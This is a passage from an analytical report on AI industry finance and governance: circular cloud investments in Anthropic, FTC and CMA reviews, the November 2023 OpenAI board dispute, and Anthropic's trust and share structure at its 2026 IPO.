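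| Date of Cahn's calculation | Lifetime revenue needed to repay one year's spending | Reported revenue of a leading lab |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $200 billion | OpenAI, $1 billion a year |
| June 2024 | $600 billion | OpenAI, $3.4 billion a year |
| June 2025 | $840 billion | OpenAI, $13 billion in 2025 |
| July 2026 | $1.5 trillion | Anthropic, about $60 billion a year |

The last revenue figure is a rumour that Cahn passes on, and it multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve. (StrictlyVC describes the $1.5 trillion as spending on infrastructure, but in Cahn's own text it is required revenue, and spending was about half that.)

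Revenue grew far faster than Cahn had expected. Anthropic, whose growth was the most striking, was not on the 2023 list. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in at least $80 billion a year, counting OpenAI at the $20 billion annual rate it reported in November 2025. That is twice the annual revenue needed from the 2023 chips over a five-year life.

But companies had kept buying chips. The four requirements in the table add up to about $3.1 trillion, or some $630 billion a year over five years, and the two labs' $80 billion is an eighth of that yearly figure. Other companies' AI revenue, such as Microsoft's and Google's, would narrow the gap, and the newest chips had barely begun to bring in revenue. Cahn thought that AI systems for writing code had given the industry a clearer way to earn its money back, but noted that people in the market now argued constantly about the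 return on the spending. The doubt of 2023 has survived, but it is now mostly about whether customers will pay enough for AI rather than whether they will pay at all.

### Andreessen's argument for speed

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, was less concerned with who would profit. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called AI's development and spread "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves". He predicted that AI would give every child a tutor, help scientists find new medicines and speed up economic growth. He argued that large companies and start-ups should be free to build it "as fast and aggressively as they can", and that governments should put no barriers in the way of open models. He saw China getting ahead as the greatest danger.

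Andreessen treats rapid progress in AI as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, so his argument gives no reason to expect a profit. He even predicted that AI companies would "compete furiously" and that customers would keep most of the value, which is the main objection to the platform argument. The essay is better read as a case against regulation. a16z had an interest in that case too, because rules that only the largest companies could afford to meet would have been hardest on young companies such as Character.AI.

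Andreessen called the idea that AI might kill everyone a "category error", arguing that a program is not alive and has no wish to kill anybody. He missed much of the concern, because a system can do great damage by carrying out a badly chosen instruction, whether or not it wants anything. His complaint that the pessimists offered no testable hypothesis was stronger, because in 2023 they could not say at what point a model would become dangerous or how anyone would know.

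AI could be as valuable as Andreessen thought and still be worth delaying. Suppose it would bring the same benefit every year for a century. A year's delay would give up about 1 per cent of the total, and would be worthwhile if the extra testing lowered the chance of a permanent catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who puts that chance near zero, as Andreessen did, will want to hurry, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent and thinks that testing helps will want to wait. Much of the essay is about AI's benefits, which don't settle which of them is right.

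Andreessen accused some supporters of regulation of being "bootleggers", who call for rules because they would profit from them. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, wrote in an annotated copy of the essay that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he gets richer the more AI succeeds. Andreessen was open about the connection, and ended by writing that his firm was "thrilled to back" the engineers building AI. His conclusion depends on his own estimate of the risk, and he would profit if others accepted it, although that does not prove him wrong.

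### Investors who thought AI was dangerous

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first round in 2021, invested because he was afraid of the technology. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (April 2023). He reasoned that if somebody was going to fund these labs anyway, it was better for the shareholders to be people who worried about safety. Tallinn had earlier backed DeepMind and joined its board. At Anthropic he gave up a board seat and argued for the appointment of Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run a research institute devoted to the dangers of AI.

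From the start, Tallinn thought it was good to have a lab that cared about safety, but that another lab also meant "proliferation", more competition and therefore faster development. Anthropic had announced in 2021 that it expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". Two years later it was selling a chatbot, and Tallinn thought the plan had failed. He was disappointed that neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic said that it does not sign petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most careful of the labs and noted that it had held back Claude for safety reasons. But he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train them.

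An investor's money displaces other money only if the lab has a fixed sum to raise. Anthropic accepted Tallinn's money and then Google's, and by May 2023 it had raised about $1.45 billion, of which the round Tallinn led made up less than 9 per cent. Critics have argued that the early money made things worse by helping another competitor get started. Tallinn has since replied that prominent founders have no trouble finding investors, so Anthropic would have raised the same amount from ordinary venture funds.

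That is probably true, but it also weakens the original plan. An investor whom a lab can easily replace adds little to the race but also has little influence over the lab. That leaves Tallinn's other reason, which is that he spends the proceeds of his investments on AI safety. He concedes that this does not work well if the danger comes soon, because he cannot donate the value of his shares until he can sell them. Wei Dai, a computer scientist with similar fears, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour.

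Some safety-minded founders and investors put their hopes in unusual company structures such as OpenAI's profit caps. Bornstein and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that these structures had "not at all hindered their fundraising efforts", which suggests that commercial investors did not expect them to cost much. By November Tallinn had lost confidence in them. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he said in Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) that the world should not rely on voluntary governance schemes "working as intended".

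## September and October 2023: Amazon, Google and money that returned as cloud revenue

In its pitch deck that spring, Anthropic had planned to raise $5 billion over two years. In the autumn, Amazon and Google together promised it up to $6 billion, within five weeks of each other. Both companies rent out computing, and Anthropic agreed to buy at least $7 billion of it from them, so much of their investment would come back to them as sales.

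### Amazon's notes and Google's instalments

On 25 September 2023 Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. It began with $1.25 billion in a convertible note and lent the other $2.75 billion on a second note in March 2024. The notes let the companies put off setting a value for Anthropic. They gave Amazon no votes, but its claim would have ranked ahead of the shareholders' if Anthropic had failed before the notes turned into shares. All of the $8 billion Amazon invested up to the end of 2025 went into convertible notes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

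In return, Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its primary cloud provider. It agreed to train and run future models on Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, and to help develop later versions of them. It would also sell Claude through Bedrock, an AWS service that gives businesses access to models from several developers. FTC staff cite press reports that Anthropic committed to spending $4 billion on AWS over five years, which equals the maximum Amazon had promised to invest.

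Google's agreement with Anthropic became public at the end of October. Google paid $500 million at once and might pay another $1.5 billion later. With the $550 million it had invested earlier in the year, its total investment could reach $2.55 billion. Anthropic reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google Cloud, which was more than that total. Neither Amazon nor Google obtained the exclusivity that Microsoft had at OpenAI.

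Amazon ran the largest cloud business but had no model to match GPT-4, which Microsoft could offer its customers. It also depended on Nvidia for most of the AI chips it rented out. When Anthropic used Amazon's Trainium chips instead, Amazon avoided paying Nvidia's profit margin. A frontier lab's use of Trainium might also persuade other customers to try it. Anthropic needed chips as much as money. One developer told reporters in 2023 that it was "literally not possible to get access" to AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance.

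### One dollar from investment to revenue

A dollar from Amazon's first note could have travelled like this:

1. Amazon lends Anthropic $1. Its cash falls by $1, but it now owns a note worth $1, so it records an investment and no expense.
2. Anthropic trains a model on AWS and pays the $1 bill with Amazon's dollar. It records $1 of costs.
3. AWS records $1 of revenue. It subtracts the cost of supplying the computing, which includes electricity, staff and the chips' loss of value. If that comes to 60 cents, AWS reports a profit of 40 cents.

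Amazon has its dollar back, has spent 60 cents on the service and still owns the note. It records new revenue and profit, although no money has come in from outside.

Anthropic really used the computing and produced a model with it, so the sale was not a sham. But the revenue is hard to interpret, because sales usually show that customers value a service enough to spend their own money on it, and here the seller had supplied the money. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other telephone equipment makers lent customers the money to buy their products. Their sales looked excellent until many of the customers failed and could not repay the loans.

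In 2023 the amounts were too small to distort Amazon's results. Spread evenly over five years, $4 billion is $800 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $91 billion that AWS took in that year. The commitment was much larger relative to Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese article about Anthropic's draft share prospectus, reports that the company's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion. Its 2024 revenue must therefore have been below $400 million, less than half the average yearly cost of the AWS commitment alone. Investors had to pay most of the bill until sales caught up.

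### What the stakes cost Amazon and Google

Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, the lab spends all of it on that company's cloud, and each dollar of service costs 60 cents to supply. The 60 cents is an assumption, since none of the cloud companies publishes what it costs to serve a lab. The investor's net cost is then

$4 billion paid out − $4 billion received + (0.60 × $4 billion) = $2.4 billion,

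and it holds a stake for which it nominally paid $4 billion. The table applies the same assumption to both of Anthropic's investors, using the most that each had promised by October 2023 and the least that Anthropic had reportedly promised in return.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $4.0 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Cloud spending that returns | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of supplying it, at an assumed 60 cents per dollar | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
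| Net cost of the stake | $2.4 billion | $1.35 billion |

Google does better because Anthropic would have to pay part of its cloud bill with money that didn't come from Google, and Google earns its margin on that part too.

If Anthropic had spent the $4 billion and then collapsed, a venture fund that invested the same amount would have lost all of it, while Amazon would have lost $2.4 billion. Amazon would have broken even if its stake had fallen to 60 per cent of the original price. A cloud company can therefore accept a higher valuation or more risk than a fund can, which helps explain why a few large companies provided most of the year's money.

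The example makes the deal look better for the investor than it would be, partly because it leaves out discounts. FTC staff found that some labs received discounts much larger than certain ones that cloud companies advertise. If supplying computing with a list price of one dollar costs 60 cents, and the lab gets 25 per cent off, each dollar it pays buys $1.33 of computing at list price, which costs 80 cents to supply. Amazon's net cost then rises to $3.2 billion.

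As with Nvidia's stakes in its customers, the saving is real only if the investor would otherwise have lost the sale. If Anthropic would have rented the same machines from AWS with another investor's money, or Amazon could have rented them to somebody else at the same price, Amazon would have earned its $1.6 billion margin anyway and the stake cost the full $4 billion. The second possibility was realistic in 2023, when one of the cloud companies wrote internally that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed GPUs for short periods. Without a discount, the true cost was between $2.4 billion and $4 billion, and the chip shortage pushed it towards the upper end.

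### What FTC staff found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their agreements and related internal documents, using its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published their findings a year later, after removing the companies' confidential information. They often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a term, so readers can match only some of the terms to a specific deal.

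| Subject | What FTC staff reported | Which deal |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes | Named, from press reports |
| Revenue | Cloud companies receive a share of labs' revenue, reportedly including what labs sell directly | Press reports cover all three deals, but staff blacked out the methods |
| Exclusivity | OpenAI uses only Microsoft's cloud | Named |
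| Decisions | A lab gives its investor advance notice of important decisions | Not named |
| Financial data | A cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer numbers | Not named |
| Model outputs | A cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs | Not named |
| Releases | A lab could not release a new model before its partner's cloud had it | Not named |
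| Capital spending | A cloud company expected to recover its spending even if the lab ran out of money | Not named |

The last five rows may describe different partnerships, so together they may not describe any real contract. Staff also blacked out the size of the discounts and many of the names in the documents they quoted.

The release clause also prevented the lab from keeping a much better model for customers who bought from it directly. One cloud company said its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the lab's own customers. It also sought equal features, prices, marketing and pay for salespeople. A cloud company that earns a share of sales on its own platform has a reason to ask for this, because the lab could otherwise draw those customers away. Such a clause could delay a release, or the lab could prepare both launches together.

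Some of the agreements required equal treatment with other clouds. Those terms probably come from Anthropic's contracts, because OpenAI had only one cloud provider at the time. The requirement to match the lab's own service could come from any of the three deals.

The cloud companies could use the information they received from the labs to plan infrastructure and to develop competing models. One called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", meaning that it could see years ahead what data centres and chips to build. This helps a supplier serve its customer and does the lab little harm. But a lab whose outputs are used to train a competing model is helping to train its own competitor. The cloud company that planned to do this thought the data "could both accelerate our development efforts" and show how much good training data was worth. One cloud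 company described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive, and one noted that its partner felt a "competitive threat" from it.

A cloud company wrote that if the lab could not raise or earn more money, the company would "at least make back" what it had spent on infrastructure, and that it could resell the capacity or use it itself. Both seem plausible for 2023, when customers were waiting for chips. But if some of the lab's payments came from the cloud company's own investment, the cloud division could recover all its spending while the company as a whole lost money. In the worked example, the cloud division receives $4 billion for a service that cost $2.4 billion, and the company still loses $2.4 billion if its stake becomes worthless. Resale would reduce the loss only while other customers wanted the machines. At the rate Cottier and colleagues assumed, a chip keeps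 about half its value after two years, and it might keep much less if the lab failed as part of a general slump.

### Antitrust objections

FTC staff said that a cloud company that owns part of a lab might withhold computing power from the lab's competitors. Their evidence shows that computing power was scarce and that large customers had more of it. In one document, a cloud company employee complained that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of the GPUs and that steep discounts encouraged hoarding. But staff reported no case of a cloud company turning away a competing lab to protect its partner. Customers who could sign contracts worth billions would have had an advantage in a shortage even if the cloud companies had owned no shares in them.

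Staff also thought the contracts could make it hard for labs to leave their cloud providers. Anthropic had to spend a fixed sum on AWS, and software written for Amazon's chips does not run on Nvidia's without changes. OpenAI appears to have still been moving its work to Azure 17 months after its 2019 agreement with Microsoft. Anthropic's ties to Amazon grew closer in November 2024, when Amazon invested a second $4 billion and Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner.

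Anthropic's later contracts with three cloud companies suggest that the 2023 investments did not tie it to one supplier. By autumn 2026 it had promised Microsoft a minimum of $44.9 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Google $121.3 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic depended on the small group of companies that could supply computing on this scale, and probably would have even if none of them had invested in it.

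The objection about information has the best evidence, because it is based on the information cloud companies received and how they planned to use it. In a post published with the findings, FTC staff asked what advantages a cloud company gained from its "triple position as an investor, intermediary, and market participant". As an intermediary, a cloud company can see which models its customers use, including models from labs it has no stake in.

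A related risk is that a cloud company might stop trying to build competitive models because it already owns part of a lab, which would leave customers with one fewer developer to choose from. Executives at one cloud company agreed that, given its investment, it made no sense to pay for generative AI twice. But all three cloud companies kept developing models, so the partnerships did not remove them as competitors.

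### Whether the investments and cloud contracts were separate

At least one of the companies said publicly that its investment was unrelated to the cloud contract and that different teams had decided on each. FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership.

Different teams may well have negotiated the investment and the cloud deal. That would matter if someone had accused Amazon of making Anthropic buy computing as a condition of the investment, but it makes little difference to the flow of money, because Anthropic needed both and could use Amazon's investment to pay Amazon's cloud bills. Some later contracts also connect investment with computing or sales. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that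 under the contracts in the exhibits to Anthropic's share prospectus, further money from Amazon depends on milestones for computing capacity, and Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the milestones. These contracts do not prove that the 2023 agreements worked in the same way, but they make a strict separation between investment and cloud sales harder to believe.

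A better defence is that the deals gave the labs discounts, engineering help and access to the clouds' business customers, which they badly needed. One of the companies believed that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and that labs needed partnerships with cloud companies to get enough computing power. If that was right, Anthropic would probably have been smaller without these deals, and customers would have had fewer good models to choose from. The same belief also supports the critics, because suppliers have a great deal of power in an industry with room for only a few developers.

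### The dissents at the FTC

The FTC's two Republican commissioners voted to publish the findings but dissented from the part on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships between five companies could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He called that part speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But he also wrote that the FTC should ensure that big technology companies do not control AI developers to blunt a competitive threat. Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days after issuing the statement.

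The other dissenter, Holyoak, joined Ferguson's statement and also wrote her own, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025). She thought the findings left "no doubt" that the three cloud companies had a significant role in shaping AI markets. She suggested a different subject for further study, whether contracts between cloud companies and labs might contain terms that restrict what users can say.

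Ferguson was right about the limits of the evidence. The staff had written that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work, and doing so would have required documents from other labs and cloud providers. But his criticism does not apply to the contract terms, which he described as adding "valuable insights". Those terms show how an investor could use its position, though not how often investors did so.

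### The British merger inquiries

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined four partnerships and blocked none. FTC staff noted in January 2025 that the CMA had closed its inquiries into Amazon and Anthropic, Google and Anthropic, and Microsoft and Inflection. The CMA ended its review of Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Reason the CMA took no action |
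|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024 | It counted as a merger, but the CMA saw no realistic prospect that it would substantially reduce competition |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small for merger law to apply |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic |
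| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gone on to acquire control |

The CMA assessed the effect on competition only for Inflection, most of whose staff Microsoft had hired in March 2024. It closed the other three cases because the partnerships did not legally count as mergers it could review, so those decisions are weak evidence that the partnerships were harmless. They show how an investment without votes or control can stay outside merger law, even when the investor is also the company's largest supplier.

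### Circular spending in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's financial position had changed a great deal by October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public, but its strategic partners still held mainly non-voting shares (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors (2026) report in *Adding it Up* that Amazon could own at most 12 per cent of Anthropic and Google at most 14.99 per cent. They add that because Anthropic identified its main shareholders and related parties by their voting shares, its largest business relationships did not appear in the sections of the prospectus where investors would normally look for them.

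The cloud companies had meanwhile become Anthropic's most important sales channel. Cloud marketplaces such as Bedrock supplied 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48 per cent in the first half of 2026. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar they collected for Anthropic, or some $351 million, according to a Reuters calculation that 龙 cites.

In 2023 the money came from investors, but by 2026 a dollar reaching the cloud companies through Anthropic could start with a customer. When a business pays $1 to use Claude through Bedrock, AWS keeps about 16 cents. Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If that average applies to the Bedrock dollar, another 55 cents goes to suppliers, many of which are the same cloud companies, so they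 could receive up to 71 cents. A year earlier, Anthropic had spent about twice its revenue on computing, so at least half of that bill had to come from investors or lenders.

Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and treats the 16 cents as a sales cost. It argues that it is the main party to the sale because it sets the price and provides the service. OpenAI told its investors and staff that this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. American accounting rules permit both ways of counting, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If the 2025 rate still applied, the difference in the first half of 2026 was

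$16.3 billion × 0.48 × 0.16 ≈ $1.25 billion,

or almost 8 per cent of revenue. OpenAI's "billions" is therefore about right for a full year. But the method does not change Anthropic's profit, and customers really did pay the money.

Anthropic presents its sales through cloud companies as a strength because they reach far more customers than it could alone. It also warns investors that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing. According to 龙, Anthropic notes that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which might influence how much computing they give it and how hard they promote its models. FTC staff had raised a similar concern about access to information in 2025.

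Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft now total $276.2 billion, about 39 times the $7 billion reported in 2023. Covering them would take eight and a half years of revenue at the rate of early 2026, although some of the contracts run for about a decade and Anthropic's sales were still rising quickly. Sean explains that Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic would have to keep paying out of savings or new investment, and the cloud providers would again receive investors' money as revenue.

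Under one of the new agreements, Anthropic receives no cash. An Anthropic subsidiary leases computing equipment from the chip company Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of the quarterly rent. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. Rijo quotes a clause that forbids Broadcom to advance any of the $42 billion as cash. Amazon's 2023 investment, by contrast, gave Anthropic money that it could have spent on something else.

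## November 2023: what OpenAI's board dispute showed about investors' power

Amazon and Google received no voting rights in return for the billions they promised Anthropic, and Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. Less than a month after Google's deal became public, a dispute at OpenAI tested how much this lack of formal power mattered. On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

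### The board's formal power

The board could act without OpenAI's investors. It controlled the for-profit company through the nonprofit, and OpenAI had told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The board's six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Piedmont Exedra reported from the *Musk v. Altman* trial that Sutskever and the outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Microsoft had a say in major decisions, but evidently not in the choice of chief executive, and it reportedly learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

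The board relied partly on a report that Sutskever had written at the other directors' request. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". In public the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples.

### The $86 billion share sale and Microsoft's job offer

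OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares in a tender offer led by Thrive Capital, a New York venture fund, at a valuation of about $86 billion. Their shares had almost tripled in value since a sale earlier that year, which valued OpenAI at no more than $29 billion, and employees of private companies seldom get a chance to sell. Press reports that weekend suggested that Thrive might not go ahead without Altman. The reports relied on unnamed sources, though any buyer would have hesitated to pay that price while the staff were threatening to leave. The sale closed in early 2024, after Altman returned.

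Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs, and its computers and licence to OpenAI's technology would have let a team that moved there continue much of its work. "We are below them, above them, around them," Nadella told an interviewer on the Monday. Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised in January. There is no public sign that Microsoft threatened to withhold the rest, but the directors must have known that Microsoft could make their position much harder.

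Late on Sunday Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new research group. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Microsoft offered jobs to all OpenAI employees, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay.

Sutskever signed the letter too. He testified in 2026 that he had changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. In a 2025 deposition, he said executives had told the board that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and Toner had replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. That was a defensible view of a nonprofit's duties, but it was unlikely to persuade employees who owned shares. The directors had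 also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over, but the merger did not happen.

Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI's board with the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept its own powers after Unilever bought the company. Unilever could not easily remove those directors, even when several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension holdings in protest. OpenAI's directors were just as secure on paper. Unlike Ben & Jerry's, though, OpenAI could have lost its business to a competitor in a weekend, because it depended on a few hundred people who could resign and on technology that Microsoft was already licensed to use.

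### Microsoft and the new board

Altman returned under a new board of three: D'Angelo, who stayed on; Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. On 29 November OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer seat, which let it attend board meetings and see confidential papers. Microsoft gave the seat up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

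Microsoft's influence on who should sit on the board came out only later, in messages shown at the trial. GeekWire reported that they showed Nadella had opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom OpenAI appointed in 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Formally, it could have. But Altman's side was consulting OpenAI's largest investor about who should supervise Altman, and that investor was judging candidates partly by its own commercial interests.

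### Did investors override the board?

Fortune's account supports the view that they did. It describes a board that acted "reportedly in part over safety concerns", gave in when the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and lost its safety-minded members. Sutskever's report supports the part about safety, since he criticised more than Altman's honesty. Sworn testimony from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, also supports it. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman was "not always" candid with her and had once told her, falsely, that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review.

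An independent review, which OpenAI's new board received in March 2024, attributed the dispute to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). This is better evidence of the directors' immediate reason for acting than of what was at stake. A part-time board learns about a lab's safety work mostly from the chief executive, so directors who cannot believe him cannot supervise safety, even if no particular model worries them.

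The review also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected the upheaval. This supports the other common explanation, that the board lost because it handled the dismissal badly and the staff were loyal to Altman. The best evidence for it is that Murati signed the letter demanding Altman's return even though, by her own testimony, he had undermined her and set executives against one another. If she preferred Altman to the board despite those complaints, employees who had heard no explanation were unlikely to side with the board.

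The two explanations are compatible. The board's silence probably started the revolt, and Microsoft's offer made it very hard to resist. Researchers who resign in protest normally have to look for new jobs, and no start-up could have given hundreds of them a supercomputer the following week. Microsoft could make their threat to leave credible without a board vote. Its claim on OpenAI's profits would have been worth little if most of the staff had left, so it may have made the offer as much to bring Altman back as to hire his staff.

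It is harder to judge how far the tender offer influenced the staff. They had a large financial reason to want Altman back, but anyone who moved to Microsoft would have risked losing the sale, so signing the letter was risky for people who cared only about the money. Some would surely have signed without owning any shares. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had lost the dispute and were not neutral, but the five days do show that investors could defeat a board without any right to overrule it, as long as the staff wanted the same thing.

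### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic had announced a different arrangement in September 2023. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form protects directors who give up some profit for safety, but it does not require them to do so.

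The trust was meant to influence who those directors are. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who could at first choose only some of the directors but would eventually choose most. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, says the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted a form of governance suited to that power.

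Anthropic's trustees have less direct control over the company than OpenAI's nonprofit directors had. They cannot dismiss the chief executive and can only appoint directors who might. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the share prospectus expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. This makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but it also makes the trust slow to act and dependent on directors who may disagree with it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

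### The founders take 50.1 per cent of the votes

Anthropic rearranged these powers when it sold shares to the public in an offering that closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
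| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors, no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than those co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6 per cent and Google's at 13.4 per cent. Amazon's figure is above the 12 per cent maximum that Cape Fear Advisors reported in October, so the terms may have changed or the limit may have been calculated differently. If either company sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain votes, but this only divides the 49.9 per cent of votes among more holders.

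The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion. The seven founders therefore own

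7 × 240 million ÷ 17 billion ≈ 10 per cent.

Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic stock. They would then own about 2 per cent and still cast 50.1 per cent of the votes.

Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders decide how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies have long used to slow hostile takeovers.

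Investors lost the most from the change. Before the offering, the seven-member board had four seats for the trust, two for ordinary stockholders and one for investors. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the ordinary stockholders' seats, and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital held the investors' seat. The trust still has four seats, but the general vote now fills the other three, so the founders can choose all three.

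The trust's four-to-three majority is less secure than it looks. Zinner notes that one of its four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three entirely on its own. In October 2026 one of the trust's seats was also empty, which left the board with three of the trust's directors and three others, the Amodeis and Razavi. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. In the post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) urged the trust to fill the vacancy.

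It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that the board would make such a decision. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has had written authority to stop a release since October 2025, under an agreement with California's attorney general.

Suppliers also have some power without votes. Their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which delivery milestones release payments, and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to pressure the company. But Microsoft's influence in November 2023 also came from what it supplied, and excluding Amazon and Google from stockholder votes does not reduce that kind of dependence.

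### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Anthropic said from the start that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and called this a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details and had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If the required majority was low, investors could have abolished the trust as soon as it became inconvenient.

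The thresholds for removing the trust turned out to be high. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its entries, lists two routes that applied from late 2025. One required the support of at least 75 per cent of the founders' voting stock, and the other required 85 per cent of all voting power. Amazon and Google had no votes, so they could not help reach the second threshold. Ordinary investors could hardly have removed the trust against the founders' wishes, and the critics' fear of a stockholder revolt was probably exaggerated by then.

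The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no override, according to loops. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes. But the trust's founding agreement was still unpublished in early October, and loops presumed that it contained some way for a large majority of stockholders to dissolve the trust.

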